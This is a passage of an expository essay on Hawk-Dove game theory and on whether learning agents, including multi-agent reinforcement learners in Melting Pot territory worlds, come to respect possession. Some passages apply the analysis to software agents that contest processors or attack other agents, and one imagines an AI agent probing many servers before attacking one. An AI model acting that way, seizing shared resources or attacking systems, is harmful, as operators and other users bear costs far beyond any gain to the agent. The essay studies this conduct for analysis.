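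The host learns as well. If it starts with equal weights and yields to a Hawk, it earns 0.5, and its probability of yielding next time rises from 50% to 60%. If it fights, it earns nothing and its probabilities do not change. Meeting Hawks can therefore only make a host more likely to yield. A host that leans towards Dove attracts visitors, the visitors learn to play Hawk, and the host then yields more reliably.

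Hosts keep yielding even though this brings them more aggressive visitors, because they can't turn visitors away and they earn 0.5 by yielding to a Hawk and 0 by fighting it. A host that yields to ten Hawks in a round earns 5 from them, five times the most an agent can earn from its own visit.

At this stage, the population has a hub-and-spoke pattern, with many Hawk visitors around a few Dove hosts. This is not yet a convention, because an agent that receives few visits may still fight as host. But the hubs also make visits, and when one finds another, it learns to play Hawk as a visitor while its own visitors keep teaching it to yield at home. The two hubs now follow the reverse convention, and Foley and colleagues report that the rest of the population quickly learns it too. Once most hosts yield, visitors have no reason to prefer the hubs, and visits spread out again. In the 2021 simulations,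 visits were most concentrated near round 5,000, and the hubs disappeared once the convention was in place.

Random errors help the hubs find each other. Without errors, the 2018 simulations usually stopped at a hybrid state in which a few hubs followed the reverse convention and visited one another, while the other agents always played Hawk. With errors, some populations reached the reverse convention at once, but most passed through the hub-and-spoke stage first. Foley and colleagues explain on the project's website that owner-respect typically emerged only if visits stayed evenly spread throughout the run. A few hosts that lean towards Dove are enough to make visits uneven.

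The effect can override some advantages for owners. Suppose a visitor that yields gets 0.6, while a host that yields gets only 0.4. Agents that spend equal time in both roles would then average 0.8 under owner-respect and 0.7 under the reverse. Foley and colleagues found that the reverse remained common even when payoffs were biased in this direction, and that owner-respect became the more frequent result only when the bias was very strong. They infer that animals defend territories mainly because territories are valuable to hold, rather than because of a convention for avoiding fights.

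The result depends on visitors being able to choose their hosts while hosts cannot choose their visitors. By the same reasoning, hosts that could choose would prefer visitors that play Dove and would then learn to play Hawk against them, which should favour owner-respect.

### One holder and many claimants

The two-player game has one owner and one intruder, but an owner may face many intruders. Suppose one owner and four intruders contest a prize, with V = 2 and C = 6 as before. If several players choose Hawk, one of them wins the prize and the other Hawks each lose C. If nobody plays Hawk, all five share the prize.

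Under owner-respect, the owner takes the prize and the four intruders yield, so there is no fight. Under the reverse convention, the owner yields, but the intruders still have to settle which of them gets the prize, and their labels don't help because all four have the same one. If two of them fight, each can expect −2. They end up in a mixed state, each playing Hawk about 16% of the time. About 13% of contests then lead to a fight, and the five agents together earn an average of 1.13 from a prize worth 2.

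This also makes the reverse convention easier to upset. An owner does better by playing Hawk if fewer than 12.5% of intruders do so, and by playing Dove if more do. Suppose 100 agents revise their behaviour one at a time, nearly always choosing the better reply but occasionally making mistakes. Owner-respect is unsettled if about 13 agents make mistakes at roughly the same time, raising the share of aggressive intruders from zero to 12.5%. The reverse convention is unsettled if about four do, lowering the share from about 16% to 12.5%. If mistakes are rare and independent, 13 together are far less likely than four, so over a long enough period the population spends nearly all its time at owner-respect. Economists call such a state stochastically stable.

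Possession matters here only because one contestant has it and the others do not. When the loss from a fight is large relative to the prize, any label that fewer contestants share has the same kind of advantage. The advantage can pass to the larger group if the loss is small, because several intruders will then fight whatever the owner does. With the same five agents and a loss worth only 30% of the prize, the reverse convention, in which the owner gives way, is harder to disrupt.

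The argument is little help in predicting how soon the favoured convention will appear. The number of mistakes needed to displace a convention grows with the population, so a large population could keep whichever convention formed first for longer than anyone would run the agents.

### Choosing counterparties and choosing targets

AI agents could meet under any of these conditions. If a scheduler assigns agents to machines at random, the situation resembles the case without partner choice, and there is no reason to expect one convention over the other. If many agents are waiting for one scarce processor, the situation resembles the contest with several claimants, which favours the holder if fights do the agents a lot of harm.

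Agents that trade with one another are closer to the model of Foley and colleagues. Suppose any agent can send a request to any other, and the two must then settle whose terms apply. An agent that gives way will attract more requests, increasingly from agents that have learned to insist. If it still makes a small profit on each request, as a seller may do at a low price, it has reason to keep giving way. The agents sending requests must be able to recognise individual agents and remember how they behaved, so this case drops the assumption of an anonymous population. An agent that can refuse requests also has a choice that the simulated hosts lacked.

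Agents that look for resources to take over also choose whom to meet, and they too could learn which holders yield. In the original Hawk-Dove payoffs, however, a holder that yields to a Hawk gets 0 rather than a small gain. A simple payoff learner would still learn to yield, since fighting gets it −2. But it would do better if intruders stayed away, so it has a motive to hide or lock the resource if it can. Foley and colleagues acknowledge that their agents never strictly prefer to opt out of an interaction, because no payoff in their model is negative.

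Giving way may also mean losing the resource permanently. In the 2018 model, a host that concedes either keeps its territory or can find another without severe loss, and according to the paper, scarce territories could change the results. Kokko and colleagues found a similar condition in a model where only territory owners breed, intruders search for territories, and losing a fight can be fatal. The reverse convention was stable when fights were dangerous, owners often died of other causes, and intruders lived long and could inspect many territories. An owner then loses relatively little by giving way. An agent that can restart its job on another machine within seconds is in much the same position, unless it would lose the only copy of its half-finished work.

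Maynard Smith suggested that the reverse convention might defeat itself, because nobody would hold a territory long enough to breed. Kokko and colleagues included this possibility in their model, and the reverse convention survived. Software agents could have the same problem. If a job needs ten minutes on a processor and newcomers arrive at random every five minutes on average, a holder that always yields has about a 14% chance of finishing before the next newcomer arrives. All the agents would get more done if they all respected ownership, but a single owner that started fighting would meet intruders that fight back.

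### Payoff differences that favour owners

With random partners, even a slight difference in value can settle the matter. Suppose the prize is worth V₁ to the owner and V₂ to the intruder. Hawk's advantage is then (V₁ − Cy)/2 for an owner and (V₂ − Cx)/2 for an intruder. Under the replicator equations, the gap between their log odds of playing Hawk grows at a rate of

(V₁ − V₂)/2 + C(x − y)/2

If owners and intruders start out equally aggressive, the second term is zero. Any premium for owners makes x larger than y, and the second term then widens the gap. Every mixed population that starts without a distinction between the roles therefore ends at owner-respect. The same happens if fighting harms owners less than intruders.

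A population can still reach the reverse convention if its intruders start out sufficiently more aggressive than its owners. With V₁ = 2.2, V₂ = 2 and C = 6, intruders must start about three percentage points more aggressive if the population is near the mixed equilibrium. Chance matters more when agents learn from individual contests, because early luck can outweigh a small payoff advantage. In Foley and colleagues' simulations with random partners, biasing the payoffs towards one convention raised its frequency in proportion to the bias but did not make it universal.

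Possession itself can create the premium. In *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights*, Eswaran and Neary (2013) model how preferences evolve. Individuals in the model come to value an object more if they possess it or have produced it, so they put more effort into keeping it than others put into taking it. An artificial agent doesn't need this preference if its situation already gives the holder more to lose. For example, a program halfway through a calculation needs the processor for only half as long as a newcomer with an identical job, and it may have to start again if it is interrupted.

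The difference can also favour the intruder. A program that has finished its main job but still holds the processor has less use for it than a newcomer with urgent work, and by the same equations a population of such holders would tend towards a convention that favours the newcomer. Where agents choose whom to visit, a small premium for owners may not be enough to make ownership prevail, because partner choice favours the opposite convention. Much higher stakes can be enough, but *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022) argues that ownership is then no longer a mere convention.

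## What have reinforcement learners done with territory?

The agents in the models so far could choose Hawk or Dove directly. In a simulated world with territory, an agent can move, turn and fire a beam, and it must learn from experience that firing at others who come near a resource is a way to keep it. In several such worlds, deep reinforcement learners have ended up holding territory that others stayed out of or could not enter.

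Newcomers that stay away from a held resource do not necessarily respect possession. They may stay away because the holder fights better, is nearer to the resource or guards the only entrance. A possession convention also works by deterrence, since intruders yield to owners that fight, but under a convention the outcome depends on which agent is the owner and which is the intruder. If two agents swap these roles and nothing else about them changes, the winner changes too. If the same agent still wins, or if the winner is whichever agent has the better position, something other than possession is settling the contest.

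### Fighting as a skill

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a collection of simulated worlds for testing how learning agents interact. In one of them, Chicken in the Matrix, eight agents walk around collecting red items, which commit them to Hawk, and green items, which commit them to Dove. When one agent hits another with a beam, the items each has collected determine the payoffs. A Hawk gets 5 against a Dove, which gets 2. Two Doves get 3 each, and two Hawks get nothing. As in the Hawk-Dove game, the best reply to Hawk is Dove, and the best reply to Dove is Hawk. But the agents are not contesting anything that one of them already holds, so neither is an owner or an intruder.

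The worlds with territory have no payoff table. An agent in Melting Pot sees a colour image of 88 by 88 pixels, which covers nine rows of squares in front of it, one row behind and five columns to either side. It does not receive the rules. To act as a Hawk, it has to recognise a rival, turn towards it and fire before the rival does. An agent that does this badly will lose fights even if it readily starts them. The value of the prize and the harm from losing also change as the agents learn, because they depend on what a resource will yield later and on what the other agents do to it.

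### Apples and a time-out beam

In an early experiment of this kind, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues trained agents to collect apples (*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, 2017). Each agent learned separately with a deep Q-network, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network in place of the table. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and an area that the agents have stripped stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Agents can also fire a beam that removes anyone it hits from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent is directly rewarded or penalized for a hit, but the target misses the chance to collect apples and the shooter spends time aiming.

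Perolat and colleagues measured four things. Efficiency is the total reward per step. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. If they collect evenly throughout an episode it is about 500, and if they collect evenly but run out of apples halfway, it is about 250. Peace is the average number of agents that are not in time-out, so each hit lowers it by 0.025. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

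equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × sum of all R)

Here Rᵢ is what agent i collects in an episode and N is the number of agents. Equality is 1 if all agents collect the same amount and 1/12 if one agent out of twelve collects everything.

For about the first 900 episodes, the agents found plenty of apples and learned not to use the beam. Then they became so good at collecting apples that they stripped the map. At the worst point, they got less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they had moved at random, and no apples remained by about the middle of an episode. From around episode 1,500, they began to fire at each other over scarce apples, and later over plentiful ones too. Peace declined, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels, because agents hit by the beam went into time-out and could not harvest.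 When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents behaved much less sustainably.

This recovery happened because fewer agents were harvesting, which reduced the pressure on apples everywhere, so it did not depend on territory. To see whether agents would learn to keep others out of an area, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent learned to control one part of the map and drive the others away from it. It moved less than they did, kept its apples growing and collected more. The eleven unarmed agents generally depleted the rest of the map.

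The armed agent's advantage is enough to explain this result. It could remove its rivals without being removed itself, which violates the assumption that the contestants fight about equally well. The unarmed agents showed no sign of respecting possession among themselves, although the armed agent's example showed that looking after one area could be beneficial.

In another experiment every agent had the beam, and the researchers varied the map. They compared walled regions with a single entrance, a version with more apples in one region, a version with extra gaps in the walls and one with no interior walls. Inequality was greater where agents could more easily keep others out. The first agent to learn to do this could take most of the rewards for a long time, and on the map with one richer region the others never caught up. Where keeping others out was harder, the first to learn had no such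 advantage.

Here the agents had equal weapons, but the successful one was walled in with only a single gap to watch. It was also more skilled for a while because it had learned earlier. Nothing on the map recorded who had arrived first, and apples had no owner's mark. In the paper's formulation, each agent chose its action from its current observation alone, so if two agents met inside a region, neither could tell which had been there longer. Even if agents had learned to keep away from one standing at an entrance, that agent's earlier arrival could not have been the reason.

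Perolat and colleagues also compared the payoffs of policies that used the beam and policies that did not, varying the number of each. After 3,000 episodes, an agent did better with the beam no matter how many others used it, although the group would have collected the most if seven agents had refrained. In the Hawk-Dove game, by contrast, fighting does worse than yielding once enough others fight. A 25-step time-out was apparently too mild to have that effect, so these agents had no reason to divide into some that fight and some that yield.

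### Guarding a room

Melting Pot includes later, sixteen-agent versions of the apple game. In Commons Harvest: Open, anyone can reach the apples. In Commons Harvest: Closed, the apples grow in rooms that a single agent can defend. Leibo and colleagues trained agents on both with A3C and V-MPO, which are general-purpose algorithms, and OPRE, which is for groups of agents. The table shows the average reward per agent when agents played with the group they had trained in.

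| | Open field | Defensible rooms |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 16.1 | 50.6 |
| OPRE | 16.2 | 52.9 |
| V-MPO | 16.3 | 99.4 |
| Random actions | 30.0 | 0.3 |

In the open field, the trained agents harvested about half as much as agents that moved at random. With rooms, they did three to six times better than in the open, because an agent that controls the entrance can leave apples to grow without losing them to others. According to Leibo and colleagues, agents that get inside can learn to shoot invaders as they come down the corridor, and once they can defend the room, they harvest it sustainably. An invader in a corridor is an easy target whoever owns the room, so the defender's position explains its success at least as well as a convention of respecting possession does.

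In a third version, each room has two entrances, so two agents have to defend it together and share the apples. The designers already knew that agents at the time had great difficulty learning to do this. To get reliable partners for testing, they penalised some agents during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. Those agents came to treat the line almost as a wall, each guarding one entrance and taking apples only from its own side.

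These agents' designers imposed the division of the room by adding a penalty to the payoffs, though an observer might conclude that the two agents respected each other's half. Without the penalty, agents that kept learning would maintain the division only if each stayed on its own side because the other would drive it back.

### Claims that others can see

Two other Melting Pot worlds, Territory: Open and Territory: Rooms, each have nine agents and many fixed resources that block movement like walls. An agent claims a resource by touching it or by hitting it with a claiming beam that reaches two squares. The resource then takes on that agent's colour, which makes possession visible. After 100 steps it starts to give its holder reward at an average rate of 0.01 per step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a resource that an agent claims at the start and keeps to the end yields a reward of about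 9.

Agents can take a resource without a fight by colouring over another agent's claim. They also have a second beam for zapping, which permanently destroys a resource after two hits and leaves a gap that agents can walk through. One hit on an agent removes it for the rest of the episode, and everything it had claimed becomes neutral again. A newcomer can therefore recolour the resource, destroy it or remove the holder, whereas an intruder in the Hawk-Dove game can only fight or yield.

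The delay makes a resource worth more to its holder than to a newcomer. Leibo and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a reward worth 1% less for each step it lies in the future. Far from the end of an episode, an active resource is therefore worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 to its holder. It is worth only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, to a newcomer that takes it, because the newcomer has to wait 100 steps before the rewards start. In the previous section's equations, even a slightly higher value to owners could tip a population towards respecting ownership. If agents in Territory did leave each other's claims alone, this difference in value could be the reason.

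The delay also removes any reason to take a resource late in an episode, because a claim made after step 900 never yields a reward. Agents that can keep track of time should therefore stop taking each other's resources by then, but this would not be evidence of a growing respect for property.

Agents that already hold resources have a lot to lose in a fight, because the loser is removed from the game. Suppose two neighbours each hold n active resources. If one removes the other, it can claim n neutral resources, worth about 0.37n to it after the delay. If it loses the exchange of fire, it loses its own n. At even odds, an attacker therefore loses about 0.31n on average. As the Hawk-Dove game assumes, the winner gains less than the loser gives up, in this case about 37% as much. The estimate leaves out the time needed to claim the new resources and the advantage of firing first, which could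 make a surprise attack worthwhile. An agent without territory also has much less to lose than the holder it attacks, which works against respect for owners.

In Territory: Open, the agents share one space and have to work out how to divide it. In Territory: Rooms, each starts in a separate room whose walls are made of resources, which strongly suggests a peaceful division. An agent can break through a wall to take more, but doing so destroys part of the territory and leaves its own room undefended. Its neighbours then have reason to invade that room, which leaves theirs undefended in turn. Leibo and colleagues point out that one greedy agent can set off a wider conflict this way.

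### What the trained agents earned

The next table gives the average reward per trained agent in both worlds. In the versions marked "shared", agents trained on the whole group's average reward. The aggressors in the last two columns are agents that became fairly aggressive while Leibo and colleagues trained them alongside extremely destructive ones.

| | Open, own group | Rooms, own group | Rooms, with one aggressor | Rooms, alone among eight aggressors |
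|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 77.3 | 236.3 | 186.4 | 27.3 |
| OPRE | 60.6 | 220.3 | 158.0 | 6.2 |
| V-MPO | 62.6 | 54.4 | 128.0 | 5.7 |
| A3C, shared | 19.7 | 199.4 | 160.4 | 12.9 |
| OPRE, shared | 58.5 | 112.2 | 70.6 | 15.3 |
| V-MPO, shared | 23.0 | 233.3 | 161.5 | 4.3 |
| Random actions | 4.8 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| Agent trained for this test | – | – | 203.8 | 273.4 |

A resource yields at most about 9, so the A3C agents, which averaged 236 in Rooms, must each have held at least 26 active resources for the equivalent of a full episode. They must have left most of their surroundings intact. But the result depends on the algorithm. V-MPO agents earned only 54 among themselves and did better with an aggressor present, for reasons that are unclear from the scores. Sharing rewards raised V-MPO's score in Rooms more than fourfold but cut A3C's score in Open to a quarter. Each figure comes from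 a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The averages also do not show who held what. When an agent is gone, others can claim its resources, and the total reward depends mainly on how many resources are intact and active. An average of 236 could come from nine agents that stayed in their own rooms or, in principle, from a few survivors that had removed the others early on. An inequality measure like the one Perolat and colleagues used would distinguish these cases, as would a count of how often a resource changed colour.

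Even if the agents did stay in their rooms, this need not show respect for ownership, because an agent that never leaves its room never intrudes. The scores among aggressors give some reason to doubt that the trained agents were good at the owner's role. A lone A3C agent's score fell from 236 to 27, while an agent trained for that situation scored 273. Leibo and colleagues say that the best policy there is often to wait for a battle and then take the territory of the agents that are gone. The drop may reflect a more general weakness with unfamiliar partners, which a later section discusses, but it is consistent with the agents having seldom needed to defend anything.

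In Territory: Open, the agents that the designers trained to test others against claimed as many resources as they could, often colouring over ones that another agent had already claimed. They seldom used the zapping beam, so taking a resource carried little risk. The designers had adjusted these agents' rewards to produce particular behaviour, so we cannot infer from this what ordinary learners would do. It does show that a visible claim is not enough by itself to make other agents leave a resource alone.

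In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) extended the collection to more than 50 worlds, including a third territory world called Territory: Inside Out, and trained each algorithm three times in each world. They also added roles, which let a world give different agents different observations and actions. An experimenter could use roles to tell agents whether they are owners or intruders, and so test separately whether agents can recognise possession and whether they act on it.

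### A race to the first claim

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, placed two agents in the same environment, Territory: Rooms, and rewarded each for being the first to claim a resource. If both made their first claim at the same moment, neither succeeded, and later claims could not change the result. With independent Q-learning, one of the two agents succeeded in 92% of test episodes, averaged over five training runs.

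This contest is a race to claim something, so it does not test whether agents respect earlier claims. It ends as soon as an agent possesses something, so an agent that went on to take everything its rival held would score the same as one that left the rival alone.

The result does show how uneven such a race can be when both sides have the same goal. The player that succeeded must have been ahead in all five runs, because its average could not have exceeded 90% if the two had done equally well in even one. The cause could be a shorter route to the first resource, or it could be chance, since Adalat and colleagues selected the best-scoring player and method for each task. If chance events in training produced a clear winner in each run, the same player would win all five one time in 16 with any one method. With the eight methods that could run on this task, this would happen at least once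 about 40% of the time.

The researchers also trained each player further against a fixed opponent and found combined improvements of only about three percentage points. They caution that this does not prove the strategies stable, since a longer search might find larger improvements. If the strategies are close to stable, the slower player has little to gain by changing its behaviour, but only because it cannot win the race.

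### Holding without fighting

Lasting possession can also arise among agents that cannot fight. In *Competing for Resources*, De Mulatier, Pinneri and colleagues simulated such agents competing for resources of different value. Only one agent can use a resource at a time, and an agent that tries an occupied one has to look for another, which lowers its payoff. When there was room for everyone, the agents learned to use different sets of resources but earned the same on average. When there were too many agents, some became lasting holders of a resource of medium value and earned more than others. These agents had been lucky early in their learning.

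A small calculation shows how luck can turn into possession. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for trying to take a resource that is free, −0.2 for a failed attempt, and 0 for not trying. If the resource is free with probability q, the average reward for trying is q − 0.2(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 1/6. When one agent almost always gets there first, q for its rivals is below 1/6, so they learn to stop trying and its hold becomes even more secure.

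Newcomers yield here because the rules do not let them take an occupied resource, as with the locked file in the first section. The agents learn where to look, and the resulting division of resources can be stable and even arbitrary, since a different agent might have been the lucky one. If newcomers could fight for an occupied resource, the same holders might lose it at once. De Mulatier and colleagues therefore show that possession can persist without aggression, but not that agents would respect it if they had the choice.

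Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained foraging agents that could pick up and drop resources. The agents learned to trade by dropping goods for each other, helped by a campfire that kept them together for long periods. They learned to avoid being cheated by their trading partners, though not always by a third agent. Some behaviour also resembled tolerated theft, in which a holder lets others take some of what it has. The takers did not yield to possession. Because no agent could fight or punish, a holder that put up with a loss was not choosing Dove over Hawk.

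### Separating respect from deterrence

An experiment in a Territory world could tell these explanations apart. It would start with two trained agents, A and B, and a single disputed resource in a symmetrical space. In half of the trials A claims the resource first, and in the other half B does. Independently of this, the experimenter places either A or B nearer to it before the contest begins. Suppose that A is the better fighter. The three explanations then predict different winners:

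| First to claim | Nearer | Winner if possession decides | Winner if strength decides | Winner if position decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | A |
| A | B | A | A | B |
| B | A | B | A | A |
| B | B | B | A | B |

The third row is the most informative, because only owner-respect predicts that a stronger, nearer agent will yield. The reverse convention would produce the opposite of every entry in the possession column. Several causes may act together, and comparing the rows would show how much each contributes. Kummer's baboon experiment, described earlier, used the same principle by swapping the roles of two males.

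The experimenter would also have to equalise what the agents stand to gain and lose. Both could begin the contest with the 100-step countdown at zero, so that the first claimant has no head start towards the reward. Each should hold the same amount of territory elsewhere, so that each would lose the same amount if removed from the game. The agents would also need to train under these conditions, or they might carry over habits learned when owners had more at stake.

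A simulator also allows a more direct comparison. The experimenter can save a moment in which a newcomer faces a rival beside a resource, then replay it many times, changing only whether the resource has the rival's colour or is neutral. If the newcomer leaves the resource alone equally often, it is avoiding the rival and the claim makes no difference. If it takes the neutral resource much more often, it is responding to the claim. It may do so because rivals fight harder for what they have claimed, but that is how a possession convention works.

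On the walled apple maps, the simplest version of the test is to swap the two agents' places mid-episode. If the former outsider can now keep the former holder out, the advantage came from controlling the entrance. If the former holder forces its way back in every time, it was the better fighter, perhaps only because it had learned to aim sooner.

Repeating the whole training process would help to show whether any respect for owners is only a convention. With equal stakes and random encounters, the earlier models predict respect for owners in about half of the runs and the reverse convention in the rest. If every run favours the owner, some remaining difference between the roles is probably the cause. Three runs would be too few to tell, since all three would favour the owner by chance one time in eight. With ten runs, that chance falls to about one in a thousand.

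## What if the prize is worth more than a fight costs?

In the apple game described above, an agent did better with the time-out beam however many others used it, so none had a reason to hold back. The Hawk-Dove game has the same property when V exceeds C. With V = 6 and C = 2 the payoffs are these:

| Payoff to the contestant playing | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (6 − 2)/2 = 2 | 6 |
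| Dove | 0 | 3 |

Hawk is now the better action against either opponent. In a population of owner-respecters, each member earns 6 as owner and 0 as intruder, an average of 3. A Hawk in that population also earns 6 as owner, but as intruder it fights and gets 2, so it averages 4. Hawks therefore spread, and everyone's earnings fall because owners face more fights. But a Hawk always earns 1 more than an owner-respecter. Once all the agents are Hawks, each earns 2.

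The game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns more by playing Hawk, whatever the other does, but two Hawks earn only 2 each, while two Doves would earn 3 each.

Agents may still see who the owner is, but this no longer affects what they should do. In the learning equations, Hawk's advantage was (V − Cy)/2 for an owner and (V − Cx)/2 for an intruder, where x and y are the probabilities that owners and intruders fight. Neither probability can exceed 1, so with these payoffs the advantage is at least 2 in both roles. Learners that follow the better payoff come to fight in both roles from any mixed start. The reverse convention also fails, because an owner that is supposed to yield gets 2 instead of 0 by fighting.

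Letting contestants choose how far to escalate does not help. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a game in which each side sets the greatest risk of injury it will accept, and found that both should accept the maximum risk if an injury would do them less harm than the prize is worth. Owners could deter intruders if the possible losses from a fight had no upper limit. In the war of attrition, for example, an owner can do so by being ready to wait longer than the prize is worth. But software often limits how long programs can wait. Suppose a resource saves a program 60 seconds, and after 10 seconds of deadlock the operating system gives it to one of the two programs at random. If both hold out, the intruder gains 30 − 10 = 20 seconds on average, so the owner cannot deter it.

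These calculations assume that both sides are equally likely to win and that opponents meet at random. A stronger agent can gain by fighting even when C exceeds V, and the threshold shifts when copies of the same agent meet often, as later sections explain.

### Contestants with little to lose

So far C has been a fixed number. *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (Grafen, 1987) defines it as the number of future offspring an animal can expect if it retreats, minus the number it can expect if it fights and loses. An animal that expects few offspring even if it retreats therefore has little to lose, even in a fight to the death.

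Suppose that an animal with a territory can expect 10 offspring, that one without a territory cannot breed, and that the loser of a fight always dies. An intruder that retreats has a probability q of finding a vacant territory later, so it can expect 10q offspring. Compared with retreating, winning a fight would gain it 10 − 10q offspring (V), and losing would deprive it of 10q (C). Owner-respect can hold only if C is greater than V, which requires q to be above one half. If q is 0.8, V is 2 and C is 8, so owner-respect can hold. If q is 0.05, V is 9.5 and C is 0.5, so the intruder should fight.

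Respect for ownership tends to lower q, because holders keep their territories and few fall vacant. It also raises V, because a winner can expect to keep what it has won. Grafen concludes that respect for ownership undermines itself if territories last, are needed for breeding and rarely fall vacant. He calls the intruders' resulting aggression the desperado effect. This qualifies a result in the first section, where an agent that had never owned anything still did best by yielding. There, C was the same for every agent, however bad its prospects were.

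The problem extends beyond ownership. Grafen calls an asymmetry divisive if respecting it means that some individuals will always lose. Adult body size is divisive, because the smallest adult would always have to yield. So is deference to younger animals, because an old animal would never win again. Deference to older animals is not divisive, because the young will grow old. By this test, a rule that served software agents in order of arrival would not be divisive, since each would get its turn. A rule that always put certain agents first could leave the others with nothing to lose by fighting.

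Desperate intruders may still look respectful. Grafen points out that an intruder may test many owners and retreat from each before it fights the weakest. An observer would record many peaceful retreats and one fight, although the intruder was looking for an owner to fight all along. Someone reading the logs of an AI agent that probed many servers before attacking one could likewise mistake its retreats for respect.

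Kokko and colleagues object that desperation gives owners as much reason to fight as it gives intruders, since an owner that loses its territory becomes an intruder itself. In their model, deadly fights also reduce the number of intruders waiting for each vacancy, which makes waiting more attractive. They tried 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risk and search speed, each time starting with a population in which everyone fought. Full or partial respect developed in 592 cases and the reverse convention in 10, while the other 398 populations went on fighting. Under partial respect, owners always defend but intruders challenge them only sometimes, in about 40% of encounters in one example.

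These proportions depend on the range of conditions the researchers sampled, and the result depends heavily on the animals' deaths. If an operator restarts every agent that loses, the number of competitors does not fall, so waiting does not become more attractive. Fighting persisted when fights seldom killed, owners stayed in place for a long time, and intruders had little time and rarely came across a territory. These conditions are also easy to imagine in a computer system.

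There is little evidence for the desperado effect in animals. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* reports that male speckled wood butterflies became bolder after losing a contest, and suggests a similar process as one explanation. Yet Grafen had chosen this species as a case where respect for owners might survive, because patches of sunlight soon disappear and new ones keep forming.

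### What a lost fight costs a software agent

Grafen's definition applies to software if we replace offspring with whatever the agent learns from or is trying to achieve. A loss adds to C only if the agent would have avoided it by yielding.

| What the loser may pay | When it adds to C |
|---|---|
| Time | Fighting takes longer than stepping aside and trying elsewhere |
| Computing power | The agent has a limited budget, or earns less reward the more it uses |
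| A failed task | The agent could still have finished the task after yielding |
| A penalty in training | An agent that yields does not receive the same penalty |
| Exclusion from a system | The agent will need that system again |

A failed task is the easiest of these to misjudge. Suppose an agent must deliver a result by noon and only one machine can produce it in time. The agent fails if it yields or if it fights and loses, so the failure adds nothing to C, however serious it is. Such an agent is a desperado in Grafen's sense. If other machines were free, the agent could yield and still finish, but a fight that crashed it would put the task at risk.

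Backups can greatly reduce what an agent loses in a fight. Suppose two agents, each three hours into a job, contest a processor that would save the winner an hour of waiting. If a fight crashes the loser and wipes out its work, V is 60 minutes and C is 180, so owner-respect can hold. If both agents save their work every ten minutes and need one minute to restart, a crash sets the loser back about six minutes on average. V is now ten times C, and both should fight. Extra processors would have the opposite effect, because they reduce V. If the loser had to wait only three minutes for another processor, a six-minute loss would be enough to make an intruder yield to an owner that fights.

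A reinforcement learner adjusts its behaviour to its reward, so a loss such as a damaged file or a higher electricity bill does not count towards C unless the designers include it in the reward. The operator can therefore lose far more from a fight than the prize is worth while each agent still gains by fighting. Even a penalty included in the reward may have little effect if it comes late. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 100 that arrives 500 steps after the fight counts as about 0.7 when the agent decides whether to fight, and as nothing if the training episode ends before the penalty arrives.

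An agent that has stopped learning will not change its habits after a penalty. It may still avoid a fight if it can foresee a penalty that would interfere with its goal. Exclusion from a system, for example, would matter to an agent with months of work to do there, but much less to one that only needs to finish a task today or one that could return under a new account.

### When high stakes favour the owner

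High stakes do not lead to constant fighting in every model. In *Convention and the Origins of Ownership*, Smead and Forber study ownership in dynamic networks, where agents learn whom to meet, as in the earlier simulations of hosts and visitors. They find that when stakes are low, ownership can be a convention but rarely develops, because these networks tend towards the reverse convention. When stakes are high, ownership becomes common but is no longer conventional.

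A practice is a convention only if some alternative would also be stable if everyone followed it. When the stakes rule out such an alternative, owners' defense of what they hold is not a convention. They defend it because they do better that way, whatever others expect.

The calculation behind the collapse in the example with V = 6 and C = 2 assumes random meetings and a prize worth the same to both sides. Changing the second assumption alone can produce ownership at high stakes. Suppose a fight costs the loser 6 and the prize is worth 8 to the owner and 4 to the intruder. The owner then does better by fighting, whatever the intruder does. An intruder that is sure to meet resistance would get (4 − 6)/2 = −1 by fighting, so it yields. The reverse convention, in which owners yield, is not stable because an owner would get (8 − 6)/2 = 1 by fighting. If the prize became worth more than 6 to the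 intruder too, both sides would fight, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The example is much simpler than a network, but it shows that the two results need not conflict. In both, the convention disappears when stakes are high. Its replacement depends on how agents meet and on whether the stakes are high for both sides or mainly for the holder.

Smead and Forber also argue that conventional ownership can have a non-conventional origin. In the same example, if the prize later fell to 4 for the owner as well, both conventions would be stable, but the population would already be following owner-respect and would have no reason to change. AI agents could likewise learn to defer to holders while holders have more at stake, and keep deferring after the difference has gone.

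### Raising the cost of a fight

Agents rarely fight in isolation, which might prevent the collapse. They may meet again, punish one another or answer to an operator, and any of these could add to what an agent loses by fighting.

Suppose the same two agents meet repeatedly, are equally likely to be the owner each time, and respond to any breach of owner-respect by fighting in every later contest. With V = 6 and C = 2, an intruder that breaks the convention gains 2 at once but then averages 2 per contest instead of 3. Yielding is therefore better only if it expects more than two further contests, or more than (V − C)/C in general. If backups cut C to 0.1, that number rises to 59, because constant fighting would reduce the agents' payoffs so little that the threat of it hardly matters. An agent that is always the intruder earns nothing from peace, so no number of future meetings will make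 it yield. A myopic learner would not compare present and future payoffs at all.

In *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus*, Skaperdas models purely self-interested people who are willing to take things by force, and finds that giving more weight to the future can even intensify their conflict. Grafen's reasoning suggests this could happen because a prize is worth more to a winner that expects to keep it for longer.

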